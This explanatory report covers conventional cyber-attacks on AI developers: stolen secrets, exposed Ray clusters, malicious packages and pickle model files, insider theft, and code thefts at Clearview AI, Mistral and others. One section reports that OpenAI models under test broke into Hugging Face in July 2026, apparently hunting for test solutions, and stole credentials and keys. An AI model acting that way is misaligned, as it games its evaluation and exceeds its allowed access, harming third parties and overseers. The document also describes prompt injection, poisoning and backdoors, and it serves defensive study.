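# Classic cyber-attacks on AI systems: theft and alteration of code and models, poisoning and ransom of training data

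## What is a classic cyber-attack on an AI system?

A classic cyber-attack on an AI system is an attack on the computers, accounts and files that a developer uses to build and run it. The attacker gets in with a stolen password, through a server left open by mistake, or by planting malicious code in a software package that the developer installs, and then copies, alters or locks what is there. This requires no knowledge of machine learning. The same methods work against AI developers as against hospitals and banks because AI systems are software on ordinary computers.

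Adversarial machine learning is a research field that studies attacks on the way models learn from data. In its taxonomy of these attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) accepts that many AI systems are vulnerable to both these and classic cyber-attacks. It leaves the classic ones, including attacks on the platforms where developers deploy their models, to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies".

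### The AI pipeline and what it stores

An AI pipeline is the chain of systems that collects data, trains a model, stores it and serves it to users. To collect data, developers of large language models, which generate text, download enormous numbers of web pages and add smaller sets that people prepare by hand. NIST gives the example of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on raw internet text, then on example answers, people's comparisons between answers, and prompts that people wrote. Companies in other fields collect medical scans, photographs of faces or customer records. The programs that collect data carry secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give a person or program access to a system.

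The developer stores the data, often on a cloud provider's machines, with raw copies beside cleaned ones. The training code sits in a repository, which keeps files together with their history of changes. The repository includes the programs that clean the data, the definition of the model's structure, the training settings, and references to outside software libraries, many of them open source. Developers sometimes type a secret into one of these files for convenience and forget to remove it.

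AI models are trained on a cluster, a group of machines with specialised chips that work together on one job. During training, the cluster holds working copies of the data, the code, the keys to the storage, and the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. NIST drafted separate security guidance for AI data centres in 2026. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft makes the operator, its customers and the owners of the models jointly responsible for protecting a shared centre, though its security measures apply mostly to the operator.

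A large training run can last for weeks, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, to avoid losing all the work in a crash. The later checkpoints are usable models. The developer chooses one and enters it in a model registry, a repository for finished models and their versions. Serving machines, which answer users' requests, load the weights from there. They also hold the developer's standing instructions to the model, logs of what users typed, and often the keys to databases and tools that the model can use.

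NIST observes that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. A model's owner may therefore run a careful security programme and still lose data or weights held by a supplier.

### Three security goals, four assets

The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) lists models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data among the components that an organisation has to secure. Intruders are mainly interested in source code, model weights, training data and secrets. Secrets are valuable mostly because they give access to the other assets.

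Security engineers usually judge a system by three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and theft breaks it. Integrity means that nobody alters it without permission. An intruder breaks integrity by data poisoning, which is adding or changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, or by inserting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Availability means that the owner can get at the asset when it is needed. Deletion ends that, and so does ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. (Researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to write "privacy" where other security engineers write "confidentiality", and NIST follows them, so a stolen model counts as a privacy compromise in its vocabulary.)

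| Asset | Confidentiality (theft) | Integrity (alteration) | Availability (ransom, deletion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Outsiders learn how the product works and may find secrets in the files | An intruder plants a backdoor or changes the training procedure | Engineers cannot build, repair or retrain |
| Model weights | Whoever has the file can run the model | An intruder swaps in an altered checkpoint | The developer restores a copy, retrains or pays |
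| Training data | Personal records leak; rivals get costly examples | An intruder poisons the data | Training stops, and some data may be impossible to collect again |
| Secrets | The thief logs in as an employee or a program | An intruder adds a key and so keeps access | Staff and programs lose access |

The columns overlap in practice. In data extortion, for instance, criminals steal data and threaten to publish or sell it unless the victim pays, which combines a breach of confidentiality with a ransom demand. Theft also does not always require much of a break-in. In 2020, the source code of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI was accessible to strangers.

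During and after training, the same weights exist in the cluster's memory, in checkpoints, in the registry and on every serving machine. A thief needs one copy, so the weights are only as secure against theft as their least protected copy. An extortionist who wants to deprive the developer of the model has to reach every copy, including backups. Someone who wants to alter the model has to pick the right copy, because changing an old checkpoint has no effect unless the developer resumes training from it or deploys it.

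### What is unusual about AI assets

Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing one file, or a handful of files. NIST cites an estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues that a model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. At two bytes a weight, a common format, the finished model takes up about one terabyte, while the text, at roughly four bytes a token, takes up more than forty. The chips, staff and data for a model of that size cost many millions of dollars, yet the finished model fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running so large a model still takes expensive hardware, which limits what a thief gains. But a thief can sell the file or rent the hardware, and smaller models run on much less.

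The contents of the file are also very hard to inspect. Megas and colleagues write that AI systems tend to behave more opaquely than other computer systems and to have vulnerabilities that are harder to identify and diagnose. A programmer who suspects tampering in ordinary software can compare two versions and read the lines that differ. Two checkpoints differ in billions of numbers even without tampering, because every step of normal training changes them, so comparing them shows that the file has changed but almost nothing about what the change does. NIST cites a result that, without extra assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

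Repair is slow for the same reason. Nobody can find the bad record inside the weights and delete it. NIST describes two ways to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The developer can retrain, either from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, or adjust the existing weights to approximate the same result. Retraining takes more computation but gives a stronger guarantee. An old clean checkpoint can therefore save much of the work of recovering from an attack, provided that the developer kept it out of the intruder's reach and can tell when the tampering began.

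### Intrusion and attack through the interface

Every attack in the table needs access that the attacker is not supposed to have. Other attacks use only a public model's normal interface, through which anyone may send an input and read the output. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a working model make a mistake. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that misled facial-recognition systems, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its developer's restrictions. Stronger passwords and closed servers don't stop either attack, because the attacker is using the service as offered.

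These attacks can be expensive for the victim. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, recorded losses of more than $77 million from an adversarial attack on a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority.

Copying a model by querying it comes closest to theft. The attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and builds a second model from them. NIST, citing Jagielski and colleagues, says that exact extraction by this route is impossible and that the attacker can only hope for a different model with similar performance. An intruder who exfiltrates the weights (copies them out of the victim's systems) has an exact copy of the original. The contrast is similar for training data. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) mentions researchers who recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for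 $200 in queries. That is alarming for anyone whose details were among them, but it is a small fraction of what a copy of the data store would contain.

The boundary between intrusion and attacks through the interface is blurry, because either can lead to the other. Someone who has stolen a model's weights can use them to work out adversarial examples at leisure, in what researchers call a white-box attack, and then send the best ones to the live service. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. If the model is an agent, with tools and permissions to act on a computer, it may carry out those instructions and act much like an ordinary intruder on the victim's network.

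### Poisoning, with or without a break-in

Data poisoning is only sometimes a classic cyber-attack, because an attacker can also do it without breaking into the developer's machines. A developer who trains on public web pages in effect lets strangers change the training data. For example, some publishers distribute a dataset only as a list of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and replace the pages. Users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and updated from its conversations, did something similar by talking to it, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day.

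An intruder with write access to the data store can get the same result by changing records there. Access controls stop the intruder but not the domain buyer. To defend against the domain buyer, NIST recommends that the dataset's publisher issue cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and that the downloader check them. This works only if the pages were clean when the publisher computed the hashes.

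NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but it also accepts that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. I think these views are compatible, because the real cases it lists (Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal) all involve systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them.

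### How MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy place intrusion

Two public references give defenders a shared vocabulary, and they treat ordinary intrusion differently. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) catalogues attacks on AI systems, drawing on real incidents and demonstrations by security teams. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each step, such as gaining a first foothold, and techniques, which are ways to achieve those goals. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. When MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK.

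Conventional intrusion is therefore part of ATLAS. Its ShadowRay case study concerns Ray, a program that spreads work across a cluster. According to Colter and colleagues, Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether senders were authorised, and security scans missed this because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers ran their own jobs on other people's clusters, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency, none of which depended on what the models had learned.

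ATLAS grew from 30 techniques at its launch to 66 by the autumn of 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the security vendor ThreatConnect lists 97 in its coverage of version 5.5.0. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and expanded coverage of agents and language models. These counts are poor evidence of how often attackers use any technique, since an entry can rest on a laboratory demonstration. MITRE now grades the evidence for each technique, and the grade "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting.

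NIST classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities include control of training data, the model and source code. NIST assumes the attacker already has this control, whereas a conventional intruder's entire task is to gain it. Supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or a supplier it trusts, are a partial exception. NIST covers poisoned data and models under that heading, but relies on existing practice for the ordinary flaws that AI inherits from other software.

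Both references are changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that the October release of ATT&CK has its own AI-focused techniques, so an analyst may now find attacks on AI in either catalogue. NIST (2026) published a draft successor to its taxonomy on 9 November that focuses on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft uses "SI" in its title matter because, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains, the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

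AI agents have also led US agencies to define a related kind of event, the control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the harm. In October 2026 guidance, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency distinguish it from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An event is a control incident only if the agent took significant actions that nobody had instructed. If an attacker planted the instructions or built a backdoor into the model, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, and the event is still an attack.

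## How do intruders get into an AI pipeline?

Intruders mostly get into an AI developer's systems the way they get into any company's. They log in with a stolen password or access key, find a server left open, hide code in a package or file the victim installs, or go through a supplier or an employee. AI teams are more exposed than most to several of these attacks because they share large clusters, depend on young open-source tools that change quickly, and download models and datasets from strangers.

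### Stolen and leaked secrets

An attacker with a working password, key or token can log in. There is no software flaw to patch, and the login may look like normal work. Attackers can get these secrets when an employee types one into a fake login page, malware copies one from a laptop, or a developer publishes code with a key still in it. Researchers who searched public code found working tokens for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

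A typical AI training environment can reach the datasets and models in storage and also holds access tokens for outside services such as Hugging Face and OpenAI, according to *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, a March 2024 report by the security company Oligo Security. Developers often pass these tokens to a training job as environment variables, settings that all the code in the job can read, including open-source code that nobody on the team has checked.

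### Misconfigured servers

Intruders can get in through a misconfigured system even when its software works as intended. For example, Clearview AI's code server required a password but let anyone register an account. AI researchers often set up servers hurriedly for experiments, and the quickest way to give a colleague access is to open the server to everyone.

Container registries store packaged programs that are ready to run. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported finding more than 8,000 that anyone on the internet could reach, twice as many as in 2023. About 70% of these accepted uploads, so a stranger could have replaced their contents, and together they held 1,453 AI models. These figures measure exposure, and attackers may have used far fewer registries.

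### ShadowRay and tools without a login

Some AI tools have no login. Ray, the cluster program targeted in the ShadowRay attacks, has a dashboard for controlling the cluster and an interface for submitting jobs, and until late 2025 neither had a login of its own. A job can be any program, so anyone whose computer could reach the dashboard could run any code they liked on the cluster. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

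In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four. The fifth was the missing login, listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10, but Anyscale declined to treat it as a flaw. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyone who can reach the dashboard already has that power by design, so protection has to come from the network around the cluster. Anyscale also feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect the network, but it promised to add one later as an extra layer of protection.

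Oligo Security agrees that users should isolate their clusters, but blames Ray's defaults for leaving many of them open. Popular set-up templates made the dashboard listen on all of the machine's network connections, and Ray's own deployment guide encouraged something similar. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know the job interface existed. Many security scanners gave no warning because they skip any flaw that the catalogue marks as disputed.

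Even a simple token check would have stopped the attackers in this case, who needed no skill beyond finding an open dashboard. Anyscale is right, though, that a login cannot replace a firewall.

Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors. Most already had cryptocurrency miners on them, or a connection that let the attacker run further commands. The seven-month duration is an inference, because Oligo saw the first miner installed on 21 February 2024 and then found that the address it contacted had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, the campaign's entry in ATT&CK, gives the same starting month, but its source is Oligo. Oligo's figure of almost a billion dollars is an estimate of the value of the machines that may have been compromised, and nobody has published a figure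 for actual losses.

On the compromised clusters, an attacker could reach:

- models in production, which they could copy or alter during training
- passwords for company databases
- SSH keys, which open connections to other machines
- cloud accounts, often with full administrator rights
- tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment service Stripe
- Hugging Face tokens that allowed the holder to overwrite a company's published models

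Oligo shows that attackers had access to most of these. The evidence of theft is strongest for password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords), because the job history contained the commands that read them out.

Anyscale responded within weeks with a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. Its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* attributed the attacks to misconfigured clusters and noted that the clusters Anyscale hosts for customers have a login.

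*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second, larger wave of attacks by a new group, which may have started in September 2024 and was active in November 2025. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand, though some were decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. The group used Ray's own scheduling to spread its program to every machine in a cluster, and used captured clusters to search for new ones. It used only about 60% of a machine's processors to avoid notice, and shut down rival miners. The code-hosting site GitHub closed the group's account on 17 November, but the group opened another within two hours.

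One server compromised in this campaign was connected to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, which Lumelsky and Elbaz describe as several years of a company's work. They do not show that anyone copied the data.

Other criminals have since adopted the same method. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) names three established malware families that now try it automatically. The security company TXOne, where Toyama works, recorded 803 attempts in the last quarter of 2025, after only sporadic ones in 2024. These attempts were against TXOne's own sensors, so they show rising interest but are weak evidence of the number of victims.

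NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the US government's record of the flaw in Ray, still carried the label "Disputed" after an update in December 2025. According to the record, Ray 2.52.0 and later versions let users require a token, but this is optional, so a cluster installed in a hurry may be as open as before. A flaw in Langflow, a program for assembling AI applications, also let strangers run code without logging in.

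### Poisoned software packages

A training program can depend on hundreds of open-source packages, each of which runs with the same rights as the developer's own code. AI teams often install very recent versions to get support for a new chip or method, which leaves little time for anyone to notice that a package is malicious.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, publishes a daily test version called a nightly. In December 2022, the nightly depended on a smaller package called torchtriton, hosted on PyTorch's own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Python's installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI, so anyone who used it to install the nightly on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package, without mistyping anything or visiting a suspicious site.

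Once a program loaded it, the malicious package collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to a thousand files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as the lookups computers make to find websites. The PyTorch team disclosed the attack on 31 December, told users to uninstall the package, renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. The stable release was unaffected. Someone claiming responsibility described the attack as security research, but victims still had to treat their keys as stolen.

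### Model files that run code

Developers routinely start from a model that somebody else trained, which they download as a file and load. In several common formats, loading the file can also run a program.

Python's standard format for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction makes Python call a named function with given inputs. Legitimate files need this because a complicated object can require its own code to rebuild it. But an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. The command runs while the file is loading, before the user can examine the model, and the file can still produce a model that works normally. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates this with two PyTorch files, an ordinary model and one whose hidden command would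 delete everything on the machine. The study lists other formats with the same weakness, including joblib, dill and some uses of HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets.

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file begins with a short header that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to specify a function call.

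Safetensors protects only the loading step. A file of maliciously altered weights still loads normally, and some models also require the user to run Python scripts, which the weight format doesn't make safe. Converting old models to the safer format also created a target, because Hugging Face's conversion service had to open pickle files. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious file could take over the service and steal its token.

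The safetensors study found that use of the format was growing, largely because of automatic conversion, but that most developers ignored the converted files Hugging Face offered them. According to *PickleBall* (2025), about 45% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. PyTorch now refuses by default to load pickle files that call functions outside an approved list, but the same paper found that such restrictions block about 15% of the popular pickle models, which tempts users to switch the protection off. The PickleBall tool works out which functions a given library's models legitimately need. In the paper's own tests, it rejected every malicious model and loaded about 80% of the harmless ones.

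Scans of Hugging Face differ widely in how many dangerous files they report. Zhao and colleagues, in *Models Are Codes* (2024), checked more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. They confirmed 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. The security company Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face with its agreement, reported in April 2025 that it had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. A scanner flags any function call that could be dangerous, and many of those are harmless, while Zhao and colleagues counted only models that they judged to be malicious. Their figure is the better estimate of malicious uploads, although it misses any that were hidden well. *PickleBall* found that existing scanners failed to catch some models already known to be malicious.

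Even a rare malicious file can reach many people. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI tool for removing private information from datasets. It topped the platform's trending list in May 2026 and delivered malware that steals passwords and keys. HiddenLayer estimated that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran it in roughly 36 hours. Download counts usually include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of infected machines was probably lower. People often treat a famous name and a high ranking as signs of safety, but a malicious repository can have both.

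### Suppliers and insiders

Other companies also hold developers' data and secrets, so intruders can steal them even if a developer's own computers are well protected. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, suffered a data theft. Hugging Face also hosts small applications, called Spaces, and stores the secrets they need to run. In 2024 it detected unauthorised access to this store. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company suspected outsiders had obtained some of the secrets, cancelled several tokens and notified the people affected.

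Insiders already have a login, so most defences against outsiders do not apply to them. AI laboratories give many researchers broad access because their experiments share weights, data and computing power, and limits on access slow the work. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Ding had uploaded the secrets to a personal account. Insiders can also do damage without stealing anything. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging a model's training.

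### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and the company's machines process it so that visitors can preview and search it. In July 2026, intruders got in through this process. They were OpenAI models under test, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and were apparently looking for the test's solutions.

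The first recovered action dates from 9 July and the last from 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. The agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, beginning on Saturday 11 July.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in through a processing worker, a machine that reads uploaded datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's summary of the two methods they used. First, a malicious dataset made the worker read files from its own disk and return their contents, including secrets and the worker's source code. The agents then hid code in a dataset's configuration, and the worker ran it.

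According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of the company's report, the agents then stole credentials belonging to the machine running the worker and took full control of that machine. Late on Saturday evening they used a stolen credential for a connector shared between several clusters. Someone had mistakenly given the connector's account unlimited administrator rights, so the credential opened all of those clusters.

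The agents kept finding secrets as they moved. A key for the company's private network let them connect to it as if they were a legitimate device. A signing key let them produce their own valid login tokens, so they no longer had to steal any. Another credential gave them write access to some of the company's source code.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. A human intruder might have given up, but an agent can try another path with almost no effort. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, cites figures from Hugging Face's report that show how uneven the defences were. The company's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one stored object that contained 136 keys.

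On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but left open whether the intrusion had affected customers. The company's report of 27 July and its later corrections describe the damage more precisely.

| Area | What the agents reached | What Hugging Face says it did not find |
|---|---|---|
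| Customer content | Five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to the test | Effects on any other customer's models, datasets, Spaces or packages |
| Internal database | The dataset service's database, including records of search queries | Changes to the database, or bulk copying from it |
| Source code | A few repositories, with permission to change them | Unauthorised changes to code or to the build process |
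| Published software | A route towards it through the source code | Tampered packages or container images |

The third column is based on the company's own examination. Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists and had logs of the agents' actions, so its account is unusually detailed for a victim's report. Still, finding no copying in the available logs doesn't prove that nothing was copied. The statement about published packages is better supported, because the company could compare the packages with their expected fingerprints.

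The investigation also shows that it can be hard to tell which secrets an intruder took. The agents had encrypted much of their traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest by reproducing the encryption key. A company that stopped at the plain search would have left most of the stolen secrets working.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated the attack code as a request for help with hacking. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, so the stolen credentials also stayed in-house. An AI-assisted system had raised the initial alarm. According to noze's summary, several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody connected them or rated them urgent enough while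 it was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, including at weekends.

### From foothold to valuable store

In most of these cases, the place where the intruder got in mattered mainly for the secrets it held. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* breaks the Hugging Face intrusion into seven steps and finds that all use techniques security testers have known for years. In several steps, the intruder collected a credential and used it somewhere else.

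The same sequence can take less than an hour, which is less time than many companies take to read an alert. On 10 May 2026 the security company Sysdig observed an attack on a public notebook, a web page in which data scientists write and run code. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes how the attacker got in through a flaw in the notebook software Marimo and took two cloud credentials from the machine. The attacker used them to fetch an SSH key from the victim's cloud storage for secrets, and then copied out a database. Sysdig believes that an AI agent carried out everything after the initial break-in.

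A defender can break this sequence at the second step without preventing every break-in. If the notebook had held no cloud credentials, or only ones that opened nothing important, the attacker would have controlled one machine, with no obvious way forward. With Hugging Face's connector, by contrast, one account with excessive rights allowed control to spread from a compromised worker to several clusters.

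Some attackers stop after the first step because it gives them what they want. Most of the ShadowRay intruders wanted processors for mining cryptocurrency and got them directly from the compromised clusters. They also had access to the models, data and keys on those machines, as did anyone else who found the dashboard.

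## What does an attacker gain from stolen source code?

An attacker who copies a developer's source code also gets anything else the engineers stored with it. At Clearview AI, this other material was more useful to an outsider than the code itself.

### Clearview AI, 2020

Clearview sells a facial-recognition app that lets police upload a photograph of someone and search for the same face in a database that, by the company's account, held 3 billion images from public social media profiles. Mossab Hussein, chief security officer of the Dubai security company SpiderSilk, found the server where Clearview kept its code. The server asked for a password, but a wrong setting let anyone sign up as a new user and log in. TechCrunch first reported this in *Security lapse exposed Clearview AI source code* (16 April 2020).

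The repository behind the login held the source code, complete enough for an outsider to build and run the apps. It also held secret keys to Clearview's cloud storage, where Hussein found the finished apps for Windows, Mac, Android and the iPhone, along with early versions that developers normally keep for testing. Apple had recently blocked the iPhone app for breaking its rules. According to Hussein, that app did not ask for a login, and he took screenshots of it searching for a photo of Mark Zuckerberg. The repository also contained tokens for Clearview's account on Slack, a messaging service, which an intruder could have used to read the company's private messages without a password.

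One storage area held about 70,000 videos of residents coming and going, filmed at face height in the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building where Clearview had been testing a security camera.

Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder, told TechCrunch that the flaw had exposed no personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers. This is hard to accept, because the videos show people's faces at their home address. Ton-That said the company had collected the videos only for debugging and with the building management's permission, though that does not mean the residents had agreed.

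Ton-That also accused SpiderSilk of extortion. The emails between the two companies, as TechCrunch describes them, do not support this. Hussein had reported the exposure and then turned down a reward because, he said, the terms would have barred him from disclosing the lapse. Companies often attach such terms to bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws.

There is no public evidence that anyone except Hussein got in. Ton-That said that a full forensic audit of "the host" had confirmed this, and that the company had replaced the keys. This is the company's own account, and the audit seems to have covered only the code server. Someone who had copied the keys earlier could have used them on the cloud storage or Slack without returning to that server, so the relevant logs are those of the storage and Slack accounts.

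Two months earlier, in February 2020, Clearview had told its customers that somebody had stolen its client list. This was a separate incident with no public link to the open code server. Clearview claimed that its servers were "never accessed", and its attorney, Tor Ekeland, said that it had patched the flaw, according to the Wikipedia article *Clearview AI*. Neither statement explains how the list got out. The list was sensitive because Clearview claimed to serve only law enforcement, while press reports described it courting Macy's, Walmart and the NBA.

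MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes the code exposure as a case study and labels it a misconfiguration. It breaks the case into conventional steps: an outsider registers an account, finds credentials in the repository, and uses them to access the cloud storage. MITRE adds that a malicious intruder could then, for example, have taken training data or tampered with later releases to make the face matching worse. Those consequences are hypothetical, and Hussein did not report reaching the database of 3 billion photographs.

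### Four uses for stolen code

A thief could have used Clearview's repository in four ways. The keys in it opened other systems. The code showed how the company worked and what it was developing, including the camera. An attacker could have searched the programs for flaws. Anyone with a copy could also have sold it, or asked for money to keep quiet, as Ton-That accused SpiderSilk of doing.

A thief can use the secrets in stolen source code, such as access tokens, the same day. In May 2026 attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft Python package. According to Wiz, a Google-owned security company quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the attackers used a GitHub account they had taken over in an earlier attack to copy the secrets from a repository it could open. Those secrets included the token for publishing the package.

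OpenAI had a similar loss the same month, when malware in TanStack, a free collection of tools for building web pages, reached two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* describes unauthorised access to a limited subset of the internal code repositories that those employees could open. The company found that the attackers took only "limited credential material". That fits the malware's design, because credentials are small, an automated program can recognise them, and they work at once.

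Knowledge of methods takes more effort to use. A developer's training code records the adjustments that make a run cheaper or more stable, and research papers usually include only some of them. The repository's history can also show what the engineers tried and abandoned, which saves a competitor from paying for the same failed experiments.

Someone who has the code can also read it for mistakes instead of probing the service from outside. An AI developer's code may include the filters that screen users' requests and the tests for those filters. An attacker who reads both learns which ways around the filters the developer has anticipated and can work out some that it hasn't.

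Finally, the thief can sell the files for others to use. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* describes how TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the attacks on durabletask and TanStack, got a poisoned code editor extension onto a GitHub employee's device, took the access tokens it found there, and copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. It then offered them for sale. The group did the same to Mistral AI.

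### Mistral AI, May 2026

Mistral AI, a French company that develops language models, also publishes software development kits (SDKs), packages that customers install so that their own programs can use its models. The attack on TanStack affected Mistral through these kits.

On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in how TanStack publishes its packages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and more than 170 packages from various projects compromised in the campaign that day. The malicious code was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole credentials from a developer's machine and used them to infect more packages, which other developers then installed.

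Checking where a package came from would not have helped. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* explains that the infected packages had valid certificates of origin because the group had hijacked tokens from TanStack's automated publishing system. The certificates correctly identified the system that built the packages, but did not show that an intruder was using it.

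Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to one developer's device and said that its wider infrastructure was unaffected. The worm published contaminated versions of the company's kits on PyPI and npm, the package registries for Python and JavaScript. According to Clubic, the npm versions were online from 22:45 UTC on 11 May until 01:53 the next morning. They did no harm because they called a file that did not exist. But for a few hours on 12 May, anyone who installed the Python version on a Linux machine and loaded it in a program started a hidden process that collected passwords and keys. Mistral told those users to clean their machines and replace every secret accessible from them. It closed its investigation on 14 May.

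Around the same time, an account using TeamPCP's name put Mistral's code up for sale on a criminal forum. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the sellers wanted $25,000 for about 450 repositories, promised to deal with only one buyer, and threatened to release everything for free within a week if nobody paid. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that they invited Mistral to buy the code. This makes the sale a form of data extortion.

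Mistral confirmed part of the story to reporters. The two accounts differ as follows.

| | What Mistral confirmed | What the sellers claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A temporary compromise of a system for managing code on 12 May | Possession of files from two Mistral collections, "mistralai" and "mistral-solutions" |
| Material | Repositories that were not critical and not part of its core code | About 450 repositories, 5 gigabytes, with code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models |
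| Customers | No effect on hosted services or on the user data it manages | Nothing explicit, though one file name refers to a 2025 request for proposals and to Pfizer |
| Research | No effect on research and testing environments | Code for experiments and future projects |
| Evidence | Its own investigation | A list of file names, and one excerpt of code |

Clubic reports that Mistral's spokesperson described the excerpt to the French press as back-end code for customer service, covering accounts, subscriptions, billing figures and data exports. That is consistent with Mistral's version, since a company can lose its billing code without losing the secrets of its models. But some of the names on the list, such as "mistral-inference-internal" and "mistral-finetune-internal", suggest code much closer to the models. Names are weak evidence either way, since a repository called "internal" may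 hold only a few scripts. Mistral's judgement that the code was "not critical" also needs caution, because a victim has every reason to play down its loss.

Mistral never confirmed the figure of 450 repositories, and the forum post included no files that anyone could download and check. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. Its entry *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) nevertheless presents the theft of 450 repositories as fact and lists training data among the stolen material. The sellers had advertised code used for training, and Mistral has not confirmed a loss of training data.

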